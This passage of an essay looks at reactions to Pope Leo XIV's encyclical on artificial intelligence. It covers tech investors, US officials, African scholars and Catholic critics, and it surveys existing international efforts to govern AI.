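The danger came up again at the Nobel laureates' summit in December. Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, told reporters that nuclear powers are bringing AI into their military operations, which increases the risk of a fatal miscalculation. Gerson called the encyclical perhaps "the most valuable warning", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026). Leo asked the laureates to help keep AI from becoming an instrument of "division, domination, or violence". "Division" and "violence" recall his April speech in Yaoundé, but calling AI an instrument implies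 that someone is using it, which fits the deliberate misuse AFP had read into that speech.

### Silicon Valley and Washington

At the launch of the encyclical, Christopher Olah of Anthropic invited the Church to "walk together" with the people building AI, and Leo accepted. Leo said the two sides would listen, speak and look for a way forward. Neither side gave up anything by agreeing to talk, and both can gain from it. The Church gets access to people who understand the technology, and an AI company gets to appear beside the pope.

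Olah was still a useful guest. He is best known for research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Independent overseers will need such methods to check a model without relying on its maker's word. A company that supports the pope's demands could give outside researchers the access to its models they need for this work now, before any law requires it.

Some technology investors have been much less friendly. In November 2025, when Leo asked the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied on X with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. Andreessen had made a more serious argument in a 2023 manifesto, where he wrote that slowing down AI would lead to deaths the technology could have prevented. Leo accepts part of this, since at the launch he praised engineers whose work could relieve "immense suffering". The argument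 is strong for a system that finds new drugs but very weak for an app that simulates a girlfriend, and a regulator can treat the two differently.

Peter Thiel, another investor and a Christian, gave lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025 on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. He suggested that such a figure could win power by promising to protect people from dangerous technology, and that the result could be a tyrannical world government. Thiel spoke before the encyclical appeared, but his view of international institutions is the opposite of Leo's. Leo is also afraid of power, and thinks a handful of companies already have too much. In October he asked for an institution whose decisions people can challenge, which would partly address Thiel's concern. It would also need limits on its authority, such as courts that can overrule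 it.

The US government has rejected that kind of institution. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later, also at the UN, Trump dismissed fears about AI altogether. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an international body without the United States could write standards but would struggle to inspect the most important laboratories.

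The administration hasn't always wanted the Church to stay out of AI. In May 2025, Vice President Vance told *The New York Times* that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI but the Church was. He may have wanted moral guidance rather than proposals for regulation.

### Objections from Africa and from within the Church

Leo's warning about colonialism has support among African scholars. In a 2020 essay, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that imported Western systems hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software. Birhane's remedy starts with Africans building technology for their own needs, which is a different emphasis from Leo's. African governments mostly want more AI. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024 that treats AI as a way to improve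 farming, healthcare and schools. From that point of view, a delay while the world designs new institutions would harm Africa more than California.

Leo's demands don't have to conflict with this, since he wanted the university in Yaoundé to train pioneers for the digital revolution. But he has said much more about restraining AI companies than about helping countries that lack AI. Calling for affordable computing power or better models in African languages would have made the encyclical's launch more relevant to the students he met in April.

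Some Catholics think that popes should keep out of such matters altogether. One speaker at the launch raised this complaint and replied that the Church speaks on social questions to accompany humanity and foster unity, as recorded in Rev's *Pope Leo XIV on AI*. A narrower objection comes from the Catholic principle of subsidiarity. Pius XI wrote in 1931 that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do well. Parents and schools can decide how children use chatbots, so an international agency doesn't need to. But no family or school can inspect a laboratory on another continent, so subsidiarity supports Leo on that task.

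At the launch, the pope said, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence," and described it as a possible building site for a better world, so the charge that he is hostile to technology is weak.

A fairer criticism is that his proposals are vague. Leo XIV told the same audience that the Church has no technical answers and doesn't want to replace the experts. John Paul II took a similar position in 1991, when he wrote that the Church "has no models to present" for the economy, since workable models have to come from the people dealing with a particular situation. This is a reasonable excuse for not drafting a law, but a weaker one for not choosing between options already under discussion. A Catholic legislator who agreed with the entire October address could vote for either inspections before a model's release or penalties after it has done harm.

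### What has been done so far

The Vatican began working on AI ethics before Leo became pope. In 2020 its Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed. The signatories promised to respect principles such as transparency and impartiality, but the document provides for no inspectors or penalties. Leo says that the principles are known and the institutions are missing, and the Vatican's own Rome Call is a good example. Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand residents, has had its own AI guidelines since January 2025.

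Under Leo, the Vatican has produced the encyclical and a study kit for parishes. At the October meeting, the Vatican's commission on AI could question outside experts. In July the Holy See also called for international cooperation, as The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reported. In November Leo discussed the encyclical with President Milei of Argentina. All of this is persuasion, which is most of what a pope can do outside Vatican City.

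Governments had also started work on international rules before the encyclical. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, after talks that the Holy See joined as an observer. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments. The panel can report on risks but can't order a company to do anything. Leo evidently didn't think such bodies were enough, because five months after the encyclical he was still asking the experts to identify the right institutions.

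*Rerum Novarum* suggests how long this might take. In that 1891 encyclical, Leo XIII called for fair wages and limits on working hours. The International Labour Organization, which sets standards on both, was founded 28 years later, after a world war and decades of pressure from trade unions, many of which disliked the Church.

The remedy Leo offered in Yaoundé doesn't depend on any government. Catholic schools have more than 60 million pupils, many of them in Africa. Bishops and religious orders run most of these schools, so Leo can't simply impose a syllabus, but he could ask them to teach lateral reading and test whether it works. One diocese could start the lessons in half of its schools this year and in the other half next year, and compare the two groups of pupils before the second group starts.
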